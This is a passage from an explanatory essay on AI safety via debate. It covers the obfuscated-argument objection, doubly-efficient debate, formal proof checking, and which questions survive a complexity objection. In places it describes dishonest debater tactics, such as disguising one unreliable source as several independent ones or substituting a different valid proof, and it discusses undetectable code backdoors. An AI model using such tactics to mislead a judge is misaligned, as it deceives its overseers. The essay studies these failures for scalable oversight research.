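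The preprint's definition of stability didn't account for this strategy, but the corrected definition does. The vote raises the argument's fractional block sensitivity from 10 to 16.7, because each of the 50 pieces gets a weight of one third. The corrected paper no longer contains the construction. Adding evidence for each link therefore doesn't rescue a long chain under either of the newer protocols.

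Evidence that bears directly on the conclusion does help. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a manuscript dates from the fifteenth century, and everybody agrees to accept that date if most of five indications support it: the paper, ink, handwriting, spelling and an owner's mark. If all five support it, the value is 5/3, well below a threshold of 4. An honest debater who first thought of a long argument from the spelling alone would have a good reason to look for the other four indications.

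The judge still has to decide whether the five indications are independent. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time when they are independent, but 10% of the time when all five rely on the same catalogue entry. According to the preprint, nobody can establish independence by asking the judge about the pieces of evidence, because that requires knowing how the evidence came about. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person given three pieces of evidence can accurately say whether they are independent.

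If the parties have agreed to accept whatever most of the independent evidence supports, a mistake about independence can let a false answer win. A dishonest debater can present one unreliable source in five forms, as if each were independent evidence. Rejecting a fragile argument, by contrast, at worst leaves a true answer unrewarded.

Jacob Pfau proposed a way to test how often debaters can find sturdy arguments. The debaters see a proof from a textbook, but the judge doesn't, and they debate whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking its logic doesn't show whether it is the textbook's proof. The honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for such a claim would look like.

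### Writing the whole argument out

An honest debater can also keep its long argument and write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* takes this approach. In its simplest form, the debate works like the review of caffeine research. The proponent writes out everything, including its predictions of human judgement, the objector disputes one step, and the judge checks that step by asking a person at most one question.

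The objector can find a false step because every step is small enough for the debaters to check themselves. If people might disagree about a step, the proponent writes down a probability that a person would say yes. The objector can dispute the probability, and the judge then tests it by asking the question repeatedly.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T. For a million steps, that is roughly 20 times the work of solving the problem, up to a constant factor. People answer the same number of questions however long the argument is, and an honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

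The paper uses the example of a legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so the claim that a contract is sound depends on every passage being right. A judge who rejected fragile arguments would reject any argument that a contract is sound. In a doubly-efficient debate, the objector has to point to a specific error, such as a misplaced comma.

Requiring a full argument also separates the two sides in the RSA-2048 debate. The honest debater can write out its primality test and the proof behind it, but the dishonest one would have to show that none of the more than 10³⁰⁰ possible factors up to the square root divides the number. A complexity objection could therefore work as a demand to write the argument out. If the proponent did so, the objector would have to name a false step or lose.

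A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested a similar approach, in which both debaters write detailed arguments at the start and then quote from each other's. Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how she imagined running debate in practice. But it covers only questions whose full argument is short enough to write down, so it gives up much of what debate was originally meant to achieve.

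A debate can be far shorter than a written proof of the same claim. Suppose a board game lasts 100 moves, with ten choices at each. Two perfect players can show who wins by playing one game, but a written proof that the first player can win must include a reply to everything the second player might do in 50 turns, which makes 10⁵⁰ lines of play. Questions about who wins such games belong to PSPACE, the large class of problems that debate could solve in the 2018 theory, which assumes the debaters play perfectly.

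The smaller class, MA, is named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited power and writes a proof of moderate length, which Arthur checks quickly using random numbers. If the claim is true, some proof must convince Arthur more than two thirds of the time, and if it is false, no proof may convince him even a third of the time. Arthur can reduce the chance of a mistake by repeating the check. He can't use the 10⁵⁰ lines of play, because there are too many for him to read or for any real debater to write.

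The doubly-efficient paper says that the most important questions for safety are arguably those with a proof of moderate length that people could in principle check. These include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and explains step by step why it would work. If this is right, debate loses less by giving up PSPACE than the theory suggests.

But "moderate" can still be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may solve a problem in a few steps that no person can judge, while a version that people can check may take many more. If the checkable version takes the cube of the original number of steps, 10,000 steps become a trillion. A model might also have learned a shortcut from its training data that nobody could justify without going through a comparable amount of data.

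The post suggests letting the objector challenge the proponent to solve related sub-problems, constructed so that the objector already knows the answers. In the RSA-2048 debate, the objector could multiply two large primes of its own choosing and ask which interval contains a factor of the product. Failing to answer would show that the proponent had no basis for its claims about the intervals, while reliably solving such problems would give the judge a reason to trust the proponent's argument without reading all of it.

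This could let honest debaters win with some long arguments, but the rules would have to define which problems count as related, because a dishonest objector would choose unfairly hard ones. It also fails for problems like the hash puzzle, where nobody can construct an example with a known answer.

### Having a machine check every step

Computers can check some arguments that are too long for any judge to check. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists all of these groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetries, and the human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, finished the work in 24 days.

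Fractional block sensitivity debates would be impractical for a proof this long. If each page contains 20 necessary inferences, the proof has 300,000 in all. The parties would need about 1.4 million debates to be 99% sure of catching a single false inference, so they would do better to check every one.

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each inference in a proof follows from fixed rules. Because it checks every one, it doesn't matter how many there are or how easily one mistake could overturn the conclusion. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a debater could offer the single sub-claim that the checker accepts the debater's proof, for a value of 1. People would still have to check that the formal statement matches the question. For this theorem that takes some care, since the statement has to define every group on the list, but it is much shorter than the proof.

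The project also found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. A judge who upheld a complexity objection to the published proof would have rejected a true theorem, but would have been right to suspect false steps. The theorem still stood because those steps could be repaired. An argument that needs every step as written can therefore be more robust than its structure suggests, and fractional block sensitivity doesn't measure whether faulty steps can be repaired.

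Formalisation is a strong reason to add an exception to the rule, under which a complexity objection should fail against any argument that a trusted checker has accepted in full. The main limit is the amount of work it takes. Dozens of agents working for twenty-four days is very little for a theorem of this size, but far too much for each question in a training run.

The exception doesn't cover arguments that rest on human judgement. A proof checker has no rule for deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, or whether patients in a trial resemble those who will take the drug. Anyone who formalises such an argument has to enter these judgements as assumptions. The checker can then confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true.

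Theory sets a similar limit. The doubly-efficient paper models human judgement as a black box, and it notes that the PCP theorem and other results about checking enormous computations are false when the computation consults one. For example, a wrong verdict on one study may be impossible to detect from the rest of the argument.

Chen and colleagues' method, which needs no second debater, avoids this problem for computations that tolerate a fraction ε of wrong judgements. But Li and colleagues show that such computations have a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, or about 4 if a quarter of the judgements can be wrong. The method therefore works for arguments that were already fairly robust to errors, but doesn't help with long, fragile ones.

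### Which kinds of question should survive the objection

In mathematics, an honest debater with a formal proof should survive the objection however long the proof is. A debater with an informal proof should survive if it can write out the steps and its opponent has the time and knowledge to check them. A debater who is confident in a conjecture because of partial results and long experience should not be able to present that confidence as a proof, but it could still argue that the conjecture is probably true.

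Code is nearly as favourable to honest debaters when it has a written specification. An opponent who suspects an error can look for an input that gives the wrong result, and the judge can check it by running the program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that an honest programmer could also provide many tests, so that the case doesn't depend on any single one.

An honest programmer can't defend the claim that a program contains no backdoor just by testing it. If one particular 64-bit number triggers the backdoor, a million random tests have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of finding it. The programmer needs a formal proof or a program simple enough to inspect. Losing to the objection is reasonable here because the programmer can often rewrite the code to make it easier to check, unlike a mathematician defending a theorem with a long proof.

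Results in empirical science should survive the complexity objection if different methods support them, and often shouldn't if they depend on a long chain of inferences from one dataset. Scientists already use a similar test. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, researchers who combine many studies typically leave out each one in turn to see how much the overall result changes. A conclusion that depends on one study would also be vulnerable to the objection. But some true results have only one line of evidence at first, and an honest debater defending such a result would have to wait for more evidence.

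Whether a forecast survives the objection depends on what the debater is trying to show. Suppose the debater argues that a bridge will probably open late because 34 of 40 similar projects did. If everyone has agreed to go by the majority, the value is 34/14, or about 2.4, so the argument survives. A forecast that needs eight events to happen in sequence has a value of 8 and fails. An honest debater loses little there, because even if each event is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the whole sequence is only 43% likely. The objection mostly penalises forecasters who are too sure of a detailed story.

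Under this rule, honest debaters lose most often on questions where experts rely on intuition. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can write an argument that would justify a layperson in being equally confident. An expert who tries to write such an argument may produce a long, fragile one that has little to do with why they believe the answer. The judge should uphold the objection that this argument is too complex to check, because the judge can't distinguish it from a dishonest argument.

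The expert could offer a track record instead. If people have confirmed that a model answered 95 out of 100 similar questions correctly, the judge has evidence that doesn't depend on following the model's reasoning. This only helps if the new question is similar to the earlier ones. Barnes also mentioned imitative generalisation, which aims to put what a model has learned from data into a form people can use to make their own predictions.

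The translation example is hard even for these methods. Nobody speaks both languages and no text exists in both, so the model has no confirmed translations to show as a track record. It may be right about the word for "river", but it has no way to win the debate when its opponent can object that its argument is too complex to check.
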